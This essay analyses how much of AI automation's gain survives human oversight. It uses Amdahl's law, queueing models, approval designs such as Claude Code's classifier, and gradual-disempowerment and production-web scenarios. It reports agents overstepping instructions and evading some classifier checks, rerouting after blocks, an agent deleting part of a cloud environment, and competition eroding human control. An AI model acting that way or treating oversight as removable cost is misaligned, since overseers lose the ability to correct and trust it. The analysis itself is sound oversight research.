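# How much of the gain from AI automation survives human oversight of key decisions

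## What a restrained actor gives up, and why the amount matters

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, act through software tools, and check the results until the task is done. Organisations that use agents must decide how much of a process to leave to them. Under full delegation, AI runs the whole process without any human decisions. A restrained actor, which may be a firm, a laboratory or a state, also uses AI widely but keeps human decisions at chosen points. It presumably gives up some speed or output in exchange for some control. If it gives up a lot, rivals that delegate fully may pull ahead.

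*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent, to fix software bugs. From a single prompt, the agent can reproduce a bug, write a fix, run the application to test it, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. It then answers comments, repairs failed builds and merges the change. People may review the pull request but don't have to. The team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

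Codex still calls a person when a task needs judgment, so this is not quite full delegation. McCarthy (2026) describes a fuller version in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Humans on his team at the software company StrongDM must not write or review code. They supply specifications and "scenarios", which are end-to-end accounts of what a user wants to do, and the agents keep working until the software satisfies them. People still decide what to build, but they delegate everything between the specification and the working product.

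A restrained firm could give the same repair to the same agent and add human review at only a few points. The agent reproduces the bug, writes the fix and tests it unattended. If the fix involves deleting a column from the customer database, the agent stops and an engineer decides whether to proceed. A person also reviews the change if the test results look odd. Once a week, someone reads twenty randomly chosen merged changes to look for problems that were missed.

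### Where the people stand

The oldest arrangement for coding agents requires a person to approve every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each file change and each command. Each request is an approval step, a point at which work stops until a person says yes or no. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that very frequent requests can make the review worse, as well as reduce the efficiency that people delegate to gain.

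At the opposite extreme, a person only watches and can interrupt. The work doesn't wait for the person, so this causes no delay until they step in. But it depends entirely on the person keeping up, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies agents working faster than people can review as a main cause of oversight failing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, includes both extremes on a scale of human involvement and describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale.

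Selective oversight lies between these extremes, and it comes in three main forms.

In sampled review, people check a randomly chosen part of the output, usually after the fact. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, does something close to this with its internal IT requests. An agent resolves password resets, access requests and similar tickets, which make up 60% of the total, with no engineer involved. Each action leaves a record of the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Dayos can wait to review these actions because it can reverse all of them.

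Exception-only escalation lets routine cases run and sends a person only those that a rule or a model flags. The fraction that reaches a person is the escalation rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Claude Code has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate model, called a classifier, that judges the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The agent then usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

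The remaining form is approval of irreversible actions, meaning actions that nobody can undo at acceptable cost. IMDA's examples of critical steps include deleting a database and making a payment above a preset amount. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong hour, but it can't unsend an email to an outside party. Other actions are only partly reversible. At Dayos, an engineer must sign off on the 30% of tickets that the company rates this way, such as corrections to the links between accounting systems. The company keeps another 10%, including production deployments and security changes, away from the agent altogether. People therefore still handle or approve 40% of the tickets, a good deal more than the phrase "only what cannot be undone" would suggest.

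Firms sometimes learn from an accident which steps need human review. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business after deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon disputes this, saying that a person misconfigured the access controls and that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. On either account, Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which added a second person's check to a consequential step.

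These forms of oversight are easy to combine, and some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of them. Anthropic presents Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, as an answer to repeated approval prompts. The user reviews the whole plan and approves the overall strategy once, before anything happens, and can still intervene later.

### Delay, paid time and good work refused

Oversight costs an organisation in three ways, and a design that lowers one of them can raise another.

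Delay is the time work spends waiting for a person. Lopopolo reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. Suppose such a run reaches an approval step at one in the morning and the engineer sees it at nine. The delay is eight hours, although the decision may take only two minutes. How much of that time the firm loses depends on whether the step is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the total time. The firm loses all eight hours if the product could not ship without that run, but it may lose nothing if the release was waiting on something else.

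Paid human time is the two minutes multiplied by the number of decisions of that kind. Two minutes may also be too low an estimate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a person who approves an agent's step properly has to know the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, and must then predict the step's effects. An organisation's review capacity, the amount of work its people can check in a given time, is limited. As Lopopolo's team produced more code, its human capacity for quality checking became the bottleneck. Handing over more work to agents still took human time. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor agent-written code until it gave much of the cleaning to agents too.

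Of the losses from restraint, wrongly refused good actions get the least attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often Anthropic's automatic reviewer makes this mistake. In a test on 10,000 real actions by employees, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to re-examine whatever the filter had flagged reduced that to 0.4%. After a needless block, the agent typically looks for another way to do the job. But the two-stage system also missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, up from 6.6% with the filter alone.

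The loss from refusals is harder to measure when the reviewers are human. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them and only 3% of individual permission requests. Those rates don't show how many of the rejected plans were sound, so we can't tell how often a rejection interrupted good work and how often it corrected a mistake at what may have been the easiest point to fix it.

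How large the total looks depends heavily on the measure. The retained share is the fraction of the full delegator's gain over working without AI that the restrained actor keeps. Relative speed is the restrained actor's speed divided by the full delegator's on the same work. Using Lopopolo's tenfold estimate as a round number, suppose a change takes ten hours by hand and one hour under full delegation. If the restrained firm adds an approval step with an invented wait of one hour, it finishes in two hours. It saves eight hours and the full delegator saves nine, so its retained share is 89% of the hours saved, but its relative speed is 50%. A manager comparing this year with last year would hardly notice the approval step, but it would be immediately obvious to a competitor racing to release the same feature.

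Measuring output gives yet another estimate. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If the whole difference came from skipping approval prompts, a developer who approves actions one at a time would produce about 80% as much as one who uses auto mode. Some of the difference may have another cause, since customers who adopt a new mode early could well have been more productive to begin with. The comparison also concerns approval of individual actions, which interrupts work the most, so it provides little evidence about selective oversight.

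### The argument from competition

Because organisations compete, none can decide whether oversight is worth the delay without considering how fast its rivals move. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this competition could strip people of influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice and partly, though less visibly, because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need. Managers and governments then come under pressure to hand over decisions as well as labour, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain "strict human oversight"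 to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly unable to compete. They also expect that a country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind one that gives more power to AI. The loss of human influence in one area then spreads to others, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to shape law and public opinion.

They argue that better-behaved AI would not be enough to stop this, because each system might do what its operator asked while the institutions as a whole drifted away from what people want.

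Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar scenario. Companies adopt software that automates management, and firms that automate less begin to fall behind. The nearly automated firms negotiate and close deals faster, so they come to trade mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks run by humans. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it, and eventually production uses up resources that people need to survive.

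Critch tells the story in several versions to show that it ends the same way each time. In one, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance. Competitive pressure works as a control loop that keeps removing whatever is slow, including humans, so stopping one company or fixing one AI system would not change the direction.

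Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A restrained actor is trying to keep roughly these things. Whether it can do so under competition depends on the size of the competitive disadvantage, and Kulveit and colleagues give no figure where they predict that disadvantage. Their prediction also concerns strict oversight. A firm that samples some of its output and signs off on a few irreversible steps might give up much less.

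The hopeful position is that human sign-off slows work only slightly unless it is the bottleneck. This reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, the standard formula for how far the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If people decide only a few consequential matters while the rest of the work continues, a restrained actor should keep nearly all of the gain. Full delegation would then add little, so the pressure to defect, which is the net benefit an actor expects from dropping oversight while its rivals keep it, would be low.

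Each step of that reasoning could fail separately. The sign-off might be the bottleneck, especially as the AI's share of the work gets faster. Oversight might give up few of the hours saved but much of the relative speed, as in the example of the one-hour wait. Even a small edge might tempt a rival if the first to finish takes most of the prize. The position also assumes that the remaining human decisions are real, but a sign-off can be quick simply because nobody reads what they are signing.

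## How much a human sign-off slows automated work

Amdahl's law began as an argument about how to build faster computers. By the 1960s, some engineers believed that single processors were nearing their limit and that further gains would come from joining many together. Amdahl (1967) replied that part of any program, such as data-management housekeeping, has to run in sequence. This housekeeping had made up about 40% of the instructions that computers ran for roughly ten years. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, programs would run at most five to seven times as fast.

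Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that people now use, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction s of it has to run in sequence. The remaining 1 − s can be shared among N processors, so it takes (1 − s)/N. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/N in total, which gives

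speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If a fifth of the job has to run in sequence, the whole job can run at most five times as fast, however many processors it uses.

*Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026), a post on the database company Electric's blog, treats human judgment as the part of a workflow that can't be sped up. This includes approvals, reviews and answers to the agent's questions about what the user meant. If human judgment makes up 40% of the workflow, improving the agent can make the whole workflow at most 2.5 times as fast. At 10%, the limit is 10 times as fast.

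An approval step doesn't quite fit this version, because it is often new work. Nobody had to sign off an agent's database change when an engineer wrote it by hand. It is easier to count in hours:

relative speed = AI time / (AI time + sign-off time)

retained share of hours saved = 1 − sign-off time / (time by hand − AI time)

### Hours saved and relative speed

A hypothetical task takes 100 hours by hand and 10 hours with AI, plus half an hour for a person to sign it off. If a better AI system does the same task in six minutes, the sign-off still takes half an hour.

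| | AI takes 10 hours | AI takes 0.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Total time with sign-off | 10.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Relative speed | 95% | 17% |
| Retained share of hours saved | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Speedup over hand work, full delegation | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Speedup over hand work, with sign-off | 9.5 times | 167 times |

Both percentages in the right-hand column are correct. We get the retained share by comparing the half hour with the time AI saves, which rises toward a maximum of 100 hours as the AI gets faster, so the sign-off takes away only a small part of the saving. The relative speed depends instead on how the half hour compares with the time the AI takes. That time can keep shrinking toward zero, so the same sign-off can make the work many times slower than it would be without one.

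The retained share shows whether AI with a sign-off is worth having. An insurer that used to spend 100 hours on a complex claim and now spends 36 minutes, including the sign-off, has nearly all the benefit it could get. Relative speed shows how far the insurer would be behind a rival without the sign-off. On a single claim it would be half an hour behind, and the customer might never notice. But in a research programme of 1,000 such tasks, each of which depends on the result of the one before, an organisation without the sign-off would finish in 100 hours, or about four days, while one with it would need 600 hours, or 25 days.

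When the gain is measured in output, the share the restrained actor keeps is close to its speed relative to the full delegator. In those 600 hours, the full delegator could finish 6,000 tasks, the restrained actor 1,000, and a person working by hand six. The restrained actor therefore keeps about 17% of the gain in output, although it keeps 99.5% of the hours saved on each task.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. A human sign-off limits automated work in a similar way. If AI gets ten times faster again and does the task in 36 seconds, the restrained actor's total time falls from 36 minutes to just under 31. Cutting the sign-off to 15 minutes would save more time. The restrained actor's speed relative to its rival also drops from 17% to 2%, because the rival gets the full tenfold speedup.

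### When a sign-off costs no time

So far the arithmetic has assumed that everything stops until the person answers. Often it doesn't have to.

Suppose a software release needs a code change, which takes six hours and then requires approval, and a translated manual, which takes ten hours and is done in parallel. The approver can take up to four hours without delaying the release, a margin that project planners call slack. If AI cuts the code change to half an hour and the translation to one hour, only half an hour of slack remains, and an approver who still takes four hours delays the release by three and a half. The approval step is now on the critical path because the other work got faster.

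An agent can also keep working while it waits. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 software tools, each labelled by whether it only reads data, changes something, or does something irreversible or far-reaching. Agents can run the read-only tools before they know whether they will need the results. If an action is risky enough to need approval, the system stores the request and runs it only after someone agrees. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a similar division for agents that have to respond in real time. Safe steps start early, unsafe ones wait for a final go-ahead, and the agent pauses only when it can do nothing more without new information.

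With a design like this, an agent waiting for permission to delete a column from the customer database could write the tests and release notes in the meantime, then discard them if the engineer says no. This could happen often, because Claude Code's users reject about two in five of its plans. But the wasted machine time usually costs much less than leaving a project idle overnight. How far an agent can run ahead depends on how much of the later work is useful only if the change is approved, and on how many of its actions are irreversible.

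Some delays don't matter because nobody needs the result right away. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit limit. Many of them did background work, such as preparing insurance approval requests for clinicians. Only 5 of the 20 cases studied through interviews needed an immediate response. A two-minute sign-off would probably be acceptable where an agent can take minutes or longer, but one that waits until Monday might not be, since "minutes or longer" covers a wide range.

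Batching requests saves the approver time but usually doesn't get each request approved sooner. If it takes five minutes to open the right systems and recall the background, and one more minute to judge each request, then twenty requests take two hours when handled separately and 25 minutes in a single batch. But if the approver opens the batch every four hours, a request that arrives at a random moment waits two hours on average before anyone looks at it. Batching therefore works well for a firm that wants high output from many unrelated tasks, but badly for a chain of dependent tasks.

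Gustafson's objection to Amdahl takes batching further. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors and achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger computer run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, rather than the same problem faster, and that the sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow.

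A restrained firm could try the same thing with approvals by giving the agent a project of 100 six-minute tasks and asking for one half-hour sign-off at the end, instead of one after every task. The project would take 10.5 hours, compared with 10 without a sign-off, which brings relative speed back to 95%. This works if a sign-off, like loading a program, takes about as long for a large job as for a small one. But a person who checks all 100 tasks in half an hour has 18 seconds for each.

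### Reading and waiting

A half-hour sign-off might be 30 minutes of careful reading, or it might be 28 minutes before anyone sees the request and two minutes of reading. Clearer summaries and smaller requests reduce the reading time, but reducing the wait requires someone to be available sooner.

Researchers try to separate these delays. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that when an agent hands work to a human, evaluators record the time until the person acknowledges the handoff separately from the time until they are competently in control. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a code change into coding, pickup (the wait for someone to start looking) and review. Work can also wait after the decision. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a finding that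 changes spend 29% to 63% of their time in review waiting to merge after reviewers have accepted them.

In the six-minute task above, having someone ready to answer at once would cut the sign-off from 30 minutes to the two minutes of reading and raise relative speed from 17% to 75%, with no loss of scrutiny. However, keeping one approver at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, and on a quiet night that person may have nothing to approve. For a firm with only a few urgent decisions a week, the cost per decision could be extremely high. A firm with hundreds a day can spread the cost across them, but it then has to handle requests that arrive while the approver is busy with earlier ones.

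### The queue in front of the reviewer

The simplest model of such a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary around an average. Queueing theorists call it M/M/1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a set of course notes, derives its main result as follows. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time. The average number of requests in the system, counting the one under review, is ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals λ/(μ − λ). By a general result called Little's law, the average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request stays. Dividing by λ therefore gives

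average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

or one divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. For a reviewer who can handle ten requests an hour, and so needs six minutes for an average one, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average total, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 1 hour |
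| 9.9 | 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 10 hours |

The reading time is the same in every row. The rest is waiting, which grows because requests arrive unevenly. When several come at once the reviewer falls behind, and earlier idle minutes can't be saved for that moment. A reviewer who is busy half the time soon catches up, but one who is busy 99% of the time has almost no spare minutes to do so. The ten hours is a long-run average that a queue starting empty would take many weeks of continuous work to approach, so a temporary rush causes much less delay than a permanently full schedule.

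A few agents can fill a reviewer's schedule. If each agent sends 1.8 requests an hour, five agents send nine, and the average request waits an hour for a decision. A sixth agent raises arrivals to 10.8 an hour, above the reviewer's capacity of 10, and the queue keeps growing by about 32 requests per 40-hour week. Nine requests an hour is a plausible load. Mathews mentions a user of Gas Town, a system that runs 20 to 30 coding agents at once, who went from five pull requests in three hours to 36 in four, or nine an hour, and had to concentrate without a break to manage it.

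On the same curve, a firm that keeps human sign-off can recover most of its speed by sending fewer requests to the reviewer. Suppose a firm with nine requests an hour finds a safe way to send only half of them. Arrivals fall to 4.5 an hour and the average time per request falls from an hour to 11 minutes, which removes more than four-fifths of the delay. Hiring a second reviewer and dividing the requests between the two would reduce the delay by the same amount but double the payroll. A firm that measures only paid review time would see that time halve but miss the larger gain in speed.

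Real review times are often more uneven than this model allows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version, in which

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average. If every review takes the same time, c² is zero and the wait is half as long as in the simple queue, where c² is one. If most reviews are quick and a few are very long, c² can be well above one.

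Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI tends to produce this second pattern. In their illustrative example, a task takes a person an hour by hand, with little variation. When AI writes a draft, a person reviews it in half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and repairing it later takes a bit over two hours on average. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to about 42. The longer wait cancels the nine minutes saved on the work, so a task takes about 93 minutes with or without AI.

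Waits become shorter with AI once tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, because the manual team is then so close to overload that the saving in average time outweighs the extra variation. If the manual team can't keep up at all, AI can enable it to, but only if review and expected repairs together take less time than doing the task by hand and enough of the work goes through the AI. These numbers are constructed, but they show that a restrained actor in a busy office can lose the hours saved as well as relative speed. The worked example of the 100-hour task assumed that only relative speed was at risk.

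Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer should check only drafts whose risk of error exceeds some threshold, and should raise the threshold as the queue grows, because every minute spent on one draft delays all those behind it. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33% when risky drafts become more common. At the higher threshold, even an alert, careful reviewer should approve a draft with a one-in-four chance of error unchecked, because checking it would delay the other drafts too much. This makes it harder to measure how much oversight slows work, since a short queue can mean that the firm has enough reviewers or that the reviewers have stopped reading most of what arrives.

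### The novelty bottleneck

Gustafson's argument depends on the human part of a job staying about the same size as the job grows, but Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that this isn't true of most work.

Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. Some are routine, which means the agent can infer what the person wants. A fraction ν, the Greek letter nu, are novel, and there the agent can't reliably guess. The person has to specify what they want on the novel decisions, verify the output, correct errors, and break the task into pieces that the agent can handle. Each of these takes some average amount of effort per decision, so

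human effort = (ν + verification + correction + decomposition) × E

If the task doubles in size, so does the human effort. A better agent lowers the numbers in the brackets, perhaps by a great deal, but the effort remains proportional to E unless all four fall to zero. Liang acknowledges that much of this follows from the assumptions, and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". The more surprising claim is that partial progress never leads to a middle range where human effort grows with, say, the square root of the task's size.

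| Liang's assumption | What would break it | What would happen to human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction settles many later choices | It could grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays fixed | The agent guesses right some of the time on many decisions | It would still grow in proportion, with less effort per decision |
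| Checking means that a person inspects a fixed share of the output | Automated tests or formal proofs do the checking | Verification could stop growing |
| The person knows at the start what they want | The person works it out along the way | It would grow at least in proportion |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The agent learns from each answer it gets | Specification could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

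Liang thinks that if the result fails, the most likely reason is that agents learn during the task. If learning reduced the chance that an agent needs a person to one in n at its nth decision, a task of 1,000 decisions would need about seven human answers, and a task of a million would need only about fourteen.

In the model, a restrained actor cannot regain its speed by making projects bigger. If the AI's time and the human's time both grow in proportion to the task, their ratio and the actor's relative speed stay the same. A project of 100 tasks, for example, would need 100 times as much sign-off time as a single task. The actor's relative speed then depends on whether human effort per decision falls as fast as the AI's time per decision.

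In Liang's simulations, when 10% of decisions are novel and the agent gets 95% of the routine ones right, every 100 decisions take about 38 units of human effort, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. Specification takes 10 of those units, verification takes 5, and correcting errors takes 23. In a harder case, with 30% of decisions novel, switching to a more accurate agent that also catches most of its own mistakes reduces the total from 84 units to 36. Liang notes that the parameters are invented and that the simulations only work through the model's own assumptions, but on these numbers a firm would save far more human time by reducing errors than by trimming its approvals.

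Human effort that grows in proportion to the work can also be very small. Liang considers an agent that works through many steps and needs a human checkpoint before its chance of having made a mistake exceeds 20%. At 95% reliability per step, a person has to check every four steps. At 99% this becomes every 22 steps and, by the same formula, every 223 at 99.9%. A job of 1,000 steps would need 250 checkpoints with the first agent and about four with the last. The number still doubles if the job does, as Liang emphasises, but a manager would care more about the fall from 250 to four. That fall does little to reduce the share of time spent on checkpoints if the AI has become 60 times faster over the same period.

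Mathews gives a reason to expect the human share to keep falling. When a reviewer catches an error, the team can write an automated test for it, so nobody needs to look for that error again. At Electric, an agent took 20 to 30 minutes to apply a change in a communication protocol across 67 files, including client software in ten programming languages. Mathews reviewed the work in a few minutes instead of hours because an existing suite of tests checked whether each version behaved correctly. This is one company's account, and the change suited automated testing unusually well because the correct behaviour was already written down. Mathews also expects teams to spend the time they save on more ambitious projects, which require new judgments, so that the human share falls and then rises again.

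It is hard to know in advance how often such judgments will come up. Liang imagines telling an agent to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction is short and anyone can check the result, but the owner may still have to decide whether to accept an app in a legal grey area, or one that collapses after six months. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal that violates them. An owner who wants to be asked will get more questions as the project grows, while one who cares only about the money can let the agent work alone.

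Adding people can finish a project sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total effort. In Liang's model of teams, more people divide the human work among them but must also spend time coordinating, and faster agents produce more output to coordinate. With illustrative parameters, when agents multiply each person's output by ten, the team size that finishes a fixed project soonest falls from 100 people to 18, and the smaller team takes 55% of the original time. A firm that hires more reviewers to speed up sign-off might find that they spend much of their time keeping one another informed.

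### How little human time the work needs

All these calculations need a figure for human time, which people usually get by observing how long the work takes now. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an unsigned essay submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that such figures can't support the conclusions people draw from them. The forum's automatic filter rejected the essay under a rule against AI-written posts, so it has no authority of its own, but its objection is a good one.

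The essay starts with a study in which researchers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and recorded how they spent their time. The physicians spent 27% of the day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If the 27% is the part that has to stay human, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 3.7. But the researchers were studying burnout and didn't ask how much of the work was necessary. Some of the time with patients may be custom, and some of the paperwork may be unnecessary with or without AI. Similarly, a record of a chief executive's day would count an hour-long meeting as an hour even if ten minutes would have been enough.

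The essay gives the example of a radiologist who is legally required to sign every report. A time study might count the whole job as human work because of that requirement, even though signing takes seconds. If a machine did the reading, the essay suggests, the radiologist could work three times as fast and still sign everything, which would cut the time per report by two-thirds without changing the law.

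For the six-minute task, replacing the half-hour sign-off with a ten-second signature raises relative speed from 17% to 97%. But a radiologist who signs in ten seconds has not usefully examined the scan, and may add little except someone to hold responsible. The essay's example concerns the minimum time for a signature, which is different from the minimum time for a check. How long a check must take depends on what it has to catch, so the human minimum has no single value even for one task.

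The essay proposes using frontier analysis, a method from economics that compares many organisations doing similar work and finds those that achieve a given result with the least input. It would show the least that anyone in the sample has managed, not the theoretical minimum. For approvals, the comparison would have to include the catch rate, the fraction of bad actions sent to reviewers that they stop. If one bank's reviewers spent four minutes on each flagged payment and another's spent twenty, and both stopped the same fraction of bad ones, the extra sixteen minutes would probably be habit. If the slower bank stopped twice the fraction, at least some of the extra time would be needed for the check.

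## What software firms show about reviewing everything

Software offers the best evidence on how much broad human review reduces the gain from AI automation. AI writes much of the code, people still review most of it, and programmers' tools record when each step happens. A programmer saves each small set of changes as a commit and gathers commits into a pull request for a colleague to review. From time to time the team packages the merged changes as a release, a version that users can install.

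EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub, the dominant platform for sharing code, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an AI agent's draft. These made up over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Developers with AI also completed single tasks 21% to 56% faster in randomised trials that He and colleagues list.

Many people in the industry think review now holds everything else up. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they can't verify AI code fast enough. Both surveys have interested backers, since Sonar sells tools for checking code and LeadDev's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI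 review. Developers who find review slow also can't know how much more their firm would ship without it. Measuring that takes data on finished work, which two groups of economists have collected.

### A model in which only reviewed work counts

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer takes the output of the one below and adds effort, such as deciding which changes belong together, reviewing them, and coordinating with other people. AI can supply some of that effort, but the model counts AI output only after a person has reviewed it. If a is the amount the AI produces at a layer, h is the human effort spent reviewing it, and φ, the Greek letter phi, is the amount one unit of human effort can review, then

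useful AI output = the smaller of a and φ × h

Suppose an engineer can review five pull requests an hour and has two hours a day for review. An agent then adds ten pull requests a day to the firm's output, whether it produces ten or fifty. The firm can get more only by finding more hours for review or by raising φ, perhaps with clearer changes or more reliable code. Full automation is the limit as φ goes to infinity, where everything the AI produces counts and the layer needs no human effort.

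The rest of the model describes how far a gain at one layer carries into the next. If x is the output of the layer below and e is the effort at this layer, this layer's output is

y = [α × x^ρ + (1 − α) × e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α sets the weight of the two inputs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is close to zero, the layer needs code and effort in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. When σ is above one, plenty of code can largely make up for scarce review.

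Now suppose AI multiplies x by a factor A while effort at this layer stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives

growth in output = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ, theta, is the percentage by which this layer's output rises when the layer below supplies 1% more. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. The growth in output therefore approaches a ceiling of

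(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3 and the exponent in the ceiling is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26, so even unlimited code raises the layer's output by only 26%. Doubling the code is enough to raise it by 21%. If θ is 0.9, the layer depends mainly on the code it receives, and unlimited code multiplies its output by 2.15.

| Ceiling on output, as a multiple of the original | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
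|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| θ = 0.75 | 1.59 | 4 | 64 |
| θ = 0.9 | 2.15 | 10 | 1,000 |

The ceiling depends heavily on σ, so the model is useful only with a good estimate of it. Demirer and colleagues estimated θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, the values that best match what happened to developers who adopted autocomplete, an early tool that suggests code as the developer types. Applied once for each of the five layers above code, the formula predicts that the 228% increase in lines of code from autocomplete would raise releases by about 9%. Infinitely many lines would raise them by 9.5%.

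Demirer and colleagues fitted these two parameters to five observations, and they call the exercise suggestive. They also assume that human effort at the later layers stays fixed, but a firm with more code than it can review could move some programmers from writing to reviewing.

In the model, unreviewed AI output is also worth nothing, so the model can't be used to estimate what a firm would gain from full delegation, which means shipping without review. A real firm that stopped reviewing would ship more software, some of it broken.

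### From commits to releases

To measure the effects, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because people in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. They compared how much each person's weekly activity had changed from its earlier average. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had ended.

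Across three generations of tools, they estimate a cumulative increase of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The cumulative figures are sums of separate estimates:

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents a developer supervises live | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
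| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The last row leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate what they contributed to releases by people. The 180% figure therefore covers three generations of tools, while the 30% figure covers only two. Supervised agents allow a like-for-like comparison, and the fall there is still very large, from 109% to 20%.

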